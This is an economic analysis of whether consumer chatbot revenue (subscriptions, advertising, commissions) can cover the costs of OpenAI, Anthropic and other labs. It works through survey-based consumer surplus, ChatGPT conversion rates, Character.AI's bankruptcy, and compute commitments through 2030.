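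Even a slight reluctance to switch would make a large difference to the labs' revenue. If each of the 200 million subscribers would pay $6 a month above cost before moving to a rival, the labs would recover their $1.2 billion a month. Over a year, this requires a switching cost of $72 per subscriber, which is less than four hours of their time at $20 an hour. But someone who already uses both ChatGPT and Gemini has already spent most of that time, so they have less reason to stay with either one.

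## How much money consumer attention brings in

Someone may value a chatbot at $100 a month and use it for free. Economists call that $100 consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. The lab receives none of this surplus and can spend only what it collects through subscriptions, advertising and commissions. It collects less when people can get a similar chatbot elsewhere for free.

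### What chatbots are worth to their users

Sales figures are a poor measure of a free product's value, so researchers ask people how much money they would want in return for giving it up. Collis and Brynjolfsson, in *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, found that people wanted $98 on average to go a month without generative AI tools. They multiplied this by 82 million American users and 12 months to get about $97 billion a year. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they compared this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024. The $97 billion was about 0.33% of American GDP, according to sex-drugs-economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025).

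A fuller estimate came from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. Each person answered yes or no to a single offer, which was a sum between $1 and $500 for giving up every AI tool for a month. The researchers chose the sum at random from seven amounts, then fitted a curve to the answers:

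share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × ln p)))

Here α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. To find the mean, the researchers added up the share of users who would refuse each offer from zero to $500.

Between the two surveys, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the estimated number of adult users rose from 99 million to 115 million. Total surplus therefore rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The $116 billion estimate uses the same $98 mean as the newspaper article's $97 billion estimate and is higher only because it counts more users.

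The median was far lower, at $11.48 in March 2026, up from $3.39. Half of American users would give up all AI tools for a month for little more than half the price of ChatGPT Plus. The mean is so much higher because a minority wanted large sums, and 12% turned down even $500. A curve fitted to the published mean and median implies that the mean would have been about $39 if the researchers had offered at most $100 instead of $500.

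These valuations probably overstate what people would pay. Nobody in the survey lost access to anything, whereas participants in the team's earlier experiments, described by Brynjolfsson (2025), risked losing access to Facebook. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. A quarter of the March sample had a paid subscription, sometimes through an employer, which suggests keen users were overrepresented.

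The bigger problem for a lab is that the question covered all AI tools at once. Someone who would want $100 to give up AI may pay nothing to keep ChatGPT if Gemini is free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. They suggest the average user may find the tools easy to substitute for one another.

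They compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. The revenue figure is rough because it comes from a forecast the research firm Gartner made halfway through the year. Even if revenue was twice as high, consumers kept most of the value.

### Subscriptions

ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan in the United States is Go, at $8 a month. It launched there in January 2026 and allowed ten times as many messages and images as the free version, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI unveils cheaper subscription, ad testing in two tiers*. Plus costs $20 a month and offers more advanced models, higher limits and Codex. Pro, for the heaviest users, cost $200 a month in January and now also has a $100 version.

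The conversion rate, the share of users who pay, has risen considerably since Evans put it at 5%.

| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 35 million | 700 million | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | Over 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% |
| End of June 2026 | About 78 million | About 1 billion | 7.8% |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% |

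*OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (mr-branding, 2026) gives the first two counts of paying users. The last comes from *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), which relays a report that OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users in the third quarter. Subtracting that gain from the count at the end of the quarter gives the June figure.

Growth may have slowed since the summer. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on 10 November that subscribers had passed 100 million (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). The company announced the milestone again on 2 December. At the summer's pace of 7 million a month, it would have had about 115 million subscribers by then, though it may have announced a round number below the true total.

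The conversion rate can also rise because subscribers are offered a cheaper plan, such as Go. At the start of 2026 OpenAI forecast that Go would reach 112 million subscribers during the year while Plus fell by 80% to about 9 million, The Information reported. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At gives the starting figures as 44 million for Plus and 3 million for Go. At American prices, excluding Pro, the 2025 subscribers paid (44 × $20) + (3 × $8), or $904 million a month. The 2026 forecast comes to (9 × $20) + (112 × $8), or $1,076 million a month. The number of paying users would rise 2.6-fold, but revenue would grow by only 19%. If every Go subscriber instead paid around $5, the price in countries such as India, revenue would fall by 18%.

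So far the shift seems to have been much smaller than OpenAI expected. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Friar said consumers supplied half. Advertising can't have been much more than $250 million of that half. The remaining $4.75 billion, divided among an average of 89 million paying users, comes to about $18 a month each. They would have averaged about $9 a month under the forecast mix of plans. Pro subscribers raise the average, but there probably aren't enough of them to double it, so tens of millions of people must still be on Plus.

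Consumer revenue grew by 20% during the quarter while the number of paying users grew by about 28%, so revenue per paying user fell by roughly 6%. Either new subscribers are choosing cheaper plans or many of them joined too late in the quarter to pay for all three months.

OpenAI doesn't publish how many people cancel. If 5% of subscribers left each month, it would have lost about 13 million over the summer and needed 35 million new or returning ones to grow by 22 million. Subscribers would stay for an average of 20 months (1 / 0.05), and someone who stayed on Plus that long would pay $400. If 10% left each month, the average would fall to ten months and the total to $200. A cheap plan could earn more over time than its monthly revenue suggests if it led people to stay longer.

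### Advertising

In February 2026 ChatGPT began showing labelled advertisements below its answers to some Americans on the free and Go plans. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system then holds an auction among advertisers to choose the advertisement. If the user's settings allow, the system also uses their wider ChatGPT activity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), chatbots appeal to advertisers because people often tell them their goal outright, whereas Google and Meta infer much of what people want from their behaviour.

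At first advertisers had little data on whether their ads worked. In April OpenAI let some of them pay only when a user clicked, and it later added ads that advertisers pay for only if they lead to a verifiable result, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI also opened a self-service system that lets small shops buy ads without speaking to a salesperson.

OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue passed $100 million within six weeks, in late March according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), and $1 billion by the end of August. Sarah Friar said it was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may be a brief peak.

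OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. A straight line through the published rates gives an estimate of a little under $1 billion. Axios reports that OpenAI expects $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030.

Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's and Facebook's rise but doubts that its situation is the same. Google and Facebook built their audiences and their advertising businesses at the same time. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users around the time it showed its first advertisement, so fast early growth in advertising revenue was to be expected. When that revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year, it amounted to about $1 a year per user.

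#### What advertisers get for their money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes an online shop whose sales from ChatGPT advertisements were three times what it spent on them over 28 days. Whether the shop made a profit depends on its margins. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, each $1 of advertising brought in 90 cents of gross profit, a loss of 10 cents. OpenAI also chose the example, so it may not be typical. A few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*.

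According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*, some advertisers reported click rates as low as 0.91% for chatbot advertisements, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search. If an advertiser pays $2 a click, showing an advertisement a thousand times earns $128 at Google's rate and about $18 at the chatbot's. These were early results, and people may be less used to clicking in a chatbot.

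Many businesses are willing to try advertising in ChatGPT. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, in 83 countries. Revenue only doubled between August and the start of the holidays, so the average advertiser was spending less than half as much as before. That is consistent with small businesses testing a new channel, and it will take about a year to see how many come back.

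#### Google, Meta and the value of a user in each region

Google's advertising business brings in $265 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). At 14 billion searches a day, that is about 5 cents a search, which is somewhat too high because the total includes YouTube. If ChatGPT's users still send 26 messages a week each, $3 billion a year comes to about 0.2 cents a message.

Where users live matters as much as how often they search. Meta published Facebook's revenue per user by region until the last quarter of 2023:

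| Region | Revenue per monthly user, October to December 2023 |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $68.44 |
| Europe | $23.14 |
| Asia-Pacific | $5.52 |
| Rest of the world | $4.50 |
| Worldwide | $13.12 |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes no such figures, but it earned 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

Advertisers pay less to reach people who have less to spend. At Facebook's rates, 100 million new users in North America would bring in $6.8 billion in a holiday quarter, while 100 million in the rest of the world would bring in $450 million. Subscriptions narrow the gap only a little, because ChatGPT Go is cheaper in India and fewer people there can afford Plus. Yet answering a message from India costs about as much as answering one from the United States. ChatGPT already has over twice as many daily users in India as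 in the United States, so its total number of users can grow quickly while revenue per user falls.

OpenAI's forecast for 2030 looks ambitious. It assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which puts advertising revenue at $36 per user. Facebook earned about $45 per user worldwide in 2023, but it had been selling advertisements for well over a decade, and its users spent much more time on it than ChatGPT's users spend on ChatGPT. Most of ChatGPT's next 1.5 billion users would also have to come from outside rich countries.

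#### Whether advertising drives people away

OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. Users can't easily check the first claim. If ChatGPT recommends a hotel and an advertisement for the same hotel appears below, the recommendation may look paid for even if it is honest. Axios notes that advertising could undermine the idea that a chatbot works for its user, and that Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl commercial to keep Claude free of ads. An opinion column in The Japan Times argues that subscriptions have given companies a reason to make chatbots as useful as possible, and that advertising will bring back the competition for attention that shaped social media.

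The evidence so far on whether advertisements put users off is thin and comes from OpenAI. David Dugan, who runs its advertising business, said in June that users were far less likely to click away after seeing an advertisement than when testing began, investingLive (2026) reported. The advertisements may have improved, or the people most annoyed by them may have stopped using ChatGPT or subscribed to Plus. OpenAI also says its measures of trust have remained strong, but has not published them. The number of users grew by a third after February, but this is weak evidence that advertisements don't put users off, because fewer than 20% of users saw one on a given day in March, according to PPC Land.

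OpenAI has more to lose from a fall in subscriptions than from a fall in ad clicks. At $18 a month, 100 million subscribers pay $21.6 billion a year. If advertising put off enough people to reduce that by 14%, the loss would cancel out the whole $3 billion in advertising revenue. The shift from Plus to Go carries a similar risk, because each person who downgrades pays $144 a year less, which advertising would have to make up. Facebook earned more than that per North American user in 2023, but ChatGPT earns less than $3 from the average user who doesn't pay.

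### Shopping commissions

In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, with the seller paying a fee on each sale. At a commission of 2%, a user would have to spend $1,550 a year through ChatGPT to bring in $31 for OpenAI. Commissions also give the lab a reason to favour shops that pay them, so they raise the same doubts about trust as advertising.

### What it would take to earn $50 billion from consumers

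OpenAI's entire annualized revenue, including business customers, is about $50 billion. A simple formula shows what it would take to earn that much from consumers alone:

revenue = U × [c × 12p + (1 − c) × a]

If 5% of 1.2 billion weekly users pay an average of $20 a month, subscriptions bring in $14.4 billion a year (60 million × $240). Reaching $50 billion a year would take another $35.6 billion from the 1.14 billion users who don't pay, or about $31 each.

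| Conversion rate | Average monthly price | Subscriptions per year | Needed from each non-paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $14.4 billion | $31 |
| 8.3% | $20 | $24.0 billion | $24 |
| 8.3% | $18 | $21.6 billion | $26 |
| 8.3% | $8 | $9.6 billion | $37 |
| 10% | $9 | $13.0 billion | $34 |
| 15% | $20 | $43.2 billion | $7 |

The third row is closest to ChatGPT today, and the fifth is closest to the mix of plans that OpenAI forecast for the end of 2026. The fifth row has twice as many paying users as the first but less subscription revenue.

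At the post-Cyber Monday rate, advertising brings in $2.70 a year for each non-paying user. (Go subscribers also see advertisements, so the revenue per viewer is slightly lower.) OpenAI would need almost ten times as much from each non-paying user to reach $50 billion, or fourteen times as much if the pre-holiday rate is the better guide. Without any advertising, it would need 231 million people, or 19% of its users, to pay $18 a month. It forecasts 306 million subscribers in 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026), but that is only 11% of the 2.75 billion users it expects by then.

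The $26 average covers large differences between countries. If a quarter of non-paying users live in rich countries and each brings in ten times as much as a user elsewhere, OpenAI needs about $80 a year from each user in rich countries and $8 from each of the others. Judging by Facebook's figures, $80 seems possible in North America but difficult in Europe. More frequent advertisements or higher prices per click would help, but users can easily leave ChatGPT for a rival with fewer advertisements.

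### Character.AI

Long sessions don't guarantee revenue. On Character.AI, for example, users chat with invented characters, often for company or entertainment. According to press reports from 2025, it had about 20 million monthly users, who spent over an hour a day on it, several times as long as people spent in the ChatGPT app. But its revenue was on track for an annual rate of about $50 million, or $2.50 per monthly user. ChatGPT now brings in about $17 per weekly user from consumers.

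Several features of the business help explain the difference. Many users were young and had little money. People flirting with fictional characters usually aren't deciding what to buy, so advertisers have less reason to pay to reach them there. Every extra hour of chat added to the company's computing costs, but subscribers paid the same $10 a month however long they talked.

Character.AI stopped trying to pay for frontier models before any family sued it over a child's death. In August 2024, Google hired the company's founders and part of their team and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology. Character.AI then stopped training its own large language models, and its interim chief executive cited the cost. The first lawsuit over a child's death came in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that the chatbot was partly to blame.

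More families sued, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle several cases. It had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and lost part of its audience as a result. The lawsuits must also have made it harder to attract investors and advertisers. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but weak revenue left the company with little money to absorb legal costs or the loss of users.

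In early December Character.AI said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. American bankruptcy law usually lets a buyer take over a business free of most earlier claims, so the old lawsuits alone shouldn't explain the low price. However, the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and bankrupt companies rarely sell for a good price. The $1 billion valuation also covered a research team that later went to Google. The $2.50 of revenue per user, earned while the service was still busy, is therefore a better measure than the auction price of what its users' attention was worth.

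## What the spending is and what would justify it

Consumer use of ChatGPT brings in about $17 per user a year. Whether that is enough depends on which costs it has to cover. Answering users' messages costs much less than developing the models, and both cost much less than the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to pay for by 2030.

### Where OpenAI's money went in 2025

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times also verified. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that research and development, which includes training, experiments and researchers' pay, cost $19.18 billion. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of that to Microsoft, most likely for computing.

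The leaked figures don't separate inference for paying users from inference for free ones. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, cites press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for free users.

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | About $4.5 billion |
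| Inference for free users | About $4 billion |
| Research and training | $19.2 billion |
| Everything else | About $6.3 billion |
| Total | $34 billion |

"Everything else" includes marketing, administration and the share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, that OpenAI pays Microsoft. On $13.07 billion of revenue, that share would be $2.6 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion for paying users gives $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion that OpenAI recorded as its cost of revenue. So OpenAI probably counted most inference for free users in its $5.73 billion of sales and marketing expenses. If so, the 43% profit margin calculated from the cost of revenue alone leaves out most of the cost of free users. However, only $527 million of the sales and marketing expenses went to Microsoft, so either other suppliers ran much of the free service or some of its cost is elsewhere in the accounts.

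Without any research or training, OpenAI would still have spent $14.8 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than its revenue.

Anthropic also spends more on developing models than on running them. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

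Headlines about these companies often give much larger losses. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, but that includes non-cash changes in the accounting value of investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares. The operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better guide to what the business costs to run.

### Losses and cash burn in 2026

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to investor documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The loss was up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Including $2.6 billion of share-based pay, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

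Cash burn differs from the operating loss, because paying staff in shares uses no cash, while buying equipment uses cash long before its full cost appears in the accounts. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. According to The Information's reporting, summarised in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), it now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the other three quarters would have to average nearly $14 billion each. The main causes of the expected burn are contracts for computing and the development of hardware, including OpenAI's own chip and a consumer device, so some of the money is for products that ChatGPT's users can't yet buy.

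*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast looks safe. Even if annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, the fourth quarter will bring in $12.5 billion, only slightly less than the nearly $13 billion OpenAI expects. The 2027 forecast is much harder to meet, because revenue would have to average more than twice its present rate across the year.

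### Contracts, plans and leaks

The largest sums in this debate are for computing that the labs have not yet used, and some are more firmly committed than others.

| Item | Amount | Status | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, computing to 2030 | About $600 billion | Plan | OpenAI told investors in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | About $856 billion | Plan | Leak of a July 2026 presentation |
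| OpenAI, agreements with Microsoft and Amazon | $250 billion and $38 billion | Contracts | Announcements in 2025 |
| Anthropic, all commitments | About $800 billion | Contracts, some easier to end than others | Prospectus, October 2026 |
| Anthropic, minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | Contracts, payable even if the capacity goes unused | Amended prospectus, November 2026 |

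OpenAI's spending plans change often. In late 2025, Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion over eight years. The $600 billion target in February was supposed to be more modest, but five months later OpenAI showed a prospective computing partner a figure of $856 billion, 43% higher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the later figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of total cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan attributes this to partners paying for much of the construction.

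Anthropic has described its obligations in a prospectus, and it can be sued if the prospectus misleads investors. These obligations include about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's TPU chips through the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver that capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

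Other contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), so Anthropic is committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic can't easily leave its suppliers, though its customers can leave at any time. Some of the risk falls on others. Epoch AI identified roughly $35 billion of debt for buying TPU systems, and Broadcom would help to cover much of it if Anthropic stopped paying.

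### Three meanings of "justified"

Spending on chatbots could be justified in any of three senses, each harder to satisfy than the one before:

1. Revenue exceeds the cost of serving users.
2. A model earns back the cost of developing it before a better one replaces it.
3. All the capital invested earns a normal return, such as 10% a year.

A lab that can't meet the first standard loses more money as it grows. One that meets only the first can survive if it stops developing new models, though it may then lose its users. A lab that meets the second can keep up with its rivals, but the investors who paid for the data centres need it to meet the third.

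### Covering the cost of serving users

ChatGPT probably meets the first standard, but not by a wide margin. It averaged around 600 million free weekly users in 2025, so inference for them cost a little under $7 each that year. There are now about 11 free users for every subscriber. At 2025 costs, serving those 11 costs $73 a year, and advertising covers about $30 of that. The subscriber pays $216 a year, which leaves $173 for the subscriber's own use after paying the rest of the free users' costs.

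That use probably costs less than $173. Dividing the full $4.5 billion cost of paid inference in 2025 by the 35 million people subscribed in the middle of that year gives $129 each. This overstates the cost per consumer, because part of the $4.5 billion went to serving business customers. On these figures, OpenAI keeps at least $44 a year per subscriber.

The calculation's weak point is that it uses 2025 costs. If serving each user cost about a fifth more today, the $44 surplus would disappear. Running an agent for an hour takes far more computing than producing a short answer. Video is also expensive. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that Sora's users made 330 million videos at a cost of about $250 million, or 76 cents per video, which is as much as six weeks of chat cost for a free user.

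The newest models also tend to have lower margins. FutureSearch had predicted margins above 50% on the models OpenAI sells through its API. It found that margins on frontier models did not stay above 50% in 2025, but the overall margin did because older, cheaper models raised the average.

### Repaying the cost of a model

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both suggested that individual models make money even though their companies don't. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue from those four months, including revenue from older models.

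OpenAI's estimated revenue was about $6 billion and its estimated inference costs were $4 billion, including free users. That left a gross profit of around $2 billion, or about 30% of revenue, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. OpenAI spent another $1 billion on pay for staff who ran the service, $0.5 billion on marketing, and $0.2 billion on offices and legal costs. It roughly broke even before paying for research, and Microsoft's share of revenue probably turned that into a loss.

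The cost of developing GPT-5 is harder to estimate because nobody can say exactly which experiments contributed to it. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months between the release of GPT-5's predecessor, o3, in April 2025 and the launch of GPT-5. This came to about $5 billion, two and a half times the gross profit GPT-5 later earned.

At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have taken more than ten months to repay its development cost, but it was OpenAI's leading model for only four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The study assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, but audited accounts that leaked later show $19.18 billion. If the extra spending was spread evenly over the year, the four months of research and development counted towards GPT-5 cost about $6.4 billion,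 and repayment would have taken more than 13 months.

These figures combine consumers with businesses. If OpenAI at least covered the cost of serving businesses, consumers contributed no more than the $2 billion total. Businesses use the same models, so it would be unfair to assign the whole research cost to consumers. But splitting that cost by revenue doesn't improve the consumer finances much, because consumer revenue still has to cover inference for free users.

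The third quarter of 2026 was probably no better by this standard. Sacra cites a projection that OpenAI's inference costs would reach $14.1 billion in 2026. If those costs rise in line with revenue, about $4 billion fell in the third quarter, which left a gross profit of $6 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI's other costs, excluding pay in shares, were about $17 billion. Not all of that was research. The inference projection may also be too low after the surge in spending, but a higher figure would only move costs from the other category to inference, and the loss would still be $10.9 billion.

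The best argument against this standard is that research remains useful after the model it was meant for is replaced. Work on GPT-5 helped OpenAI develop GPT-6, so charging it all to four months of sales is harsh. Sevilla and colleagues also point out that investors often accept years of losses from a growing company. Uber accumulated a $32.5 billion deficit over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023. OpenAI expects to burn more cash than that in 2026 alone, so it needs either far more patient investors than Uber had or a much larger market.

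### A normal return on everything

To meet the third standard, OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would have to bring in an average of roughly $100 a year each, about six times what they bring in now. This assumes that OpenAI spends $600 billion on infrastructure over five years, or $120 billion a year. That spending covers computing for both training and inference, but not staff or marketing.

If OpenAI rents the capacity, the $120 billion also includes the owner's profit. If investors instead put up the $600 billion at the start, and the equipment is worthless after five years, they need more than their money back. At an annual return of r over n years, the yearly payment on an investment I is

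payment = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With a return of 10%, this gives $158 billion a year, or $132 per user.

Each user would have to contribute less if there were more users or if businesses supplied some of the revenue. The table leaves out the 10% return and uses OpenAI's forecast of 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030 for the larger audience.

| Spending over five years | Per year | Per user, 1.2 billion users | Per user, 2.75 billion users | Same, if businesses pay half |
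|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $120 billion | $100 | $44 | $22 |
| $856 billion | $171 billion | $143 | $62 | $31 |

The $22 in the last column isn't far above today's $17, but it assumes that OpenAI has 2.75 billion users for all five years, a number it expects to reach only at the end. Most of the additional users would also live in poorer countries. Consumers could plausibly pay for part of this infrastructure, but it seems very unlikely that they could pay for all of it.

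### HSBC's estimate of the funding gap

In November 2025, the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need $207 billion by 2030 beyond the money already available to it. HSBC expected OpenAI to have cloud and infrastructure costs of $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030, and revenue of just over $213 billion in 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*).

HSBC's forecast for OpenAI depended heavily on consumers. It assumed that ChatGPT would reach about 3 billion users by 2030, or 44% of the world's adults, and that the share who paid would rise from 5% to 10%. ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* gives expected revenue of $129 billion from consumers and $386 billion from businesses. These figures must describe the whole market, although the article attributes them to OpenAI, because together they are more than twice HSBC's revenue forecast for the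 company. HSBC expected OpenAI's share of the consumer market to fall from 71% to 56%, which would give it $72 billion from consumers in 2030, or $24 per user.

HSBC also estimated that OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, nearly enough to close the gap, if 20% of users paid instead of 10%. It estimated that an extra 500 million users would add only $36 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 2.7 billion extra users to match the gain from doubling the share who pay, and there may not be that many people left to recruit.

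Data from 2026 so far support most of these assumptions. The number of weekly users grew by 50% in the year to September, faster than the roughly one-third a year needed to reach 3 billion by 2030. The conversion rate is already 8.3%. Revenue per consumer is $17 and rising toward $24, although cheaper plans could reverse that.

The assumption about competition has proved the least accurate. HSBC left Gemini out of its market, but by May 2026 Gemini had 27.7% of assistant users and ChatGPT had 46.4%. Even without Gemini, ChatGPT's share would have been about 64%, so if the two measures are comparable, it has fallen faster than HSBC expected.

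OpenAI's own forecast, presented in July, now implies a smaller gap. The company expects to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 and raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it still needs $156 billion. But it is counting on $350 billion of revenue in 2030, 64% more than HSBC forecast. 凤凰网's *AI太烧钱* (2026) reports that the same presentation put OpenAI's total revenue for the five years at $840 billion, slightly less than the $856 billion for computing and infrastructure.

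### JPMorgan's estimate for the whole industry

JPMorgan calculated in late 2025 that the AI industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to give investors a 10% return on its spending through 2030. The bank equated that to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user or $180 from every Netflix subscriber, OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* reports.

The $650 billion could come from any mixture of consumers and businesses. JPMorgan did not forecast that consumers would pay all of it, although these comparisons are often quoted as though they had to. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a later note from the bank's asset-management arm, repeats the iPhone comparison and describes monetisation as already under way.

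Still, consumers now pay little by comparison. JPMorgan's figure would require $417 a year from each of about 1.5 billion iPhone users, while ChatGPT has about 100 million subscribers who each pay $216 a year. Its total consumer revenue was $5 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $20 billion a year, or 3% of the $650 billion. Other chatbots add to that, but the total is still a small fraction of the $650 billion.

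Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan has since raised its estimate of investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. JPMorgan expects $4.1 trillion of that to be debt. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the investment, it is now about $700 billion a year.

Even $650 billion a year may be too low. If it was meant to pay for $5.1 trillion of investment, it equals less than 13% of that sum. By the payment formula above, investors would need about 16 years to recover their money with a 10% return, even if running the data centres cost nothing. The buildings and power connections may last that long, but labs usually want newer chips after five or six years.

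### What cheaper computing changes

The price of getting an answer of a given quality from an AI model falls by a median factor of 50 a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. Part of this decline comes from better chips and part from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result with less computation. If users were content with last year's model, serving them would soon cost almost nothing.

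But OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, to $8.4 billion, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. Having more users explains much of the increase in cost, but not the fall in the margin. The cost of serving one person is

cost per user = number of tokens × computation per token × price of computation

If the last two factors together fall by 90%, but the user replaces short questions with an agent that uses 20 times as many tokens, the total cost doubles. The lab bears the whole increase on a flat subscription, whereas business customers who pay by the token pay more when they use more.

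Computing costs may have fallen relative to revenue in 2026. If OpenAI's inference costs come to $14.1 billion on revenue of $35 billion, they will have fallen from 64 cents to 40 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic, which relies more on businesses, cut its total spending on computing from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. Labs can therefore benefit from savings on computing, at least while demand is growing quickly.

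Better algorithms also reduce the cost of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

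That amount of computation costs only about $140 million. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, priced here at $2 each. Yet Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on computing for research and development in six months of 2026. Most of that money must go on things other than training runs for the models it releases, such as experiments, failed attempts and models it keeps for its own use.

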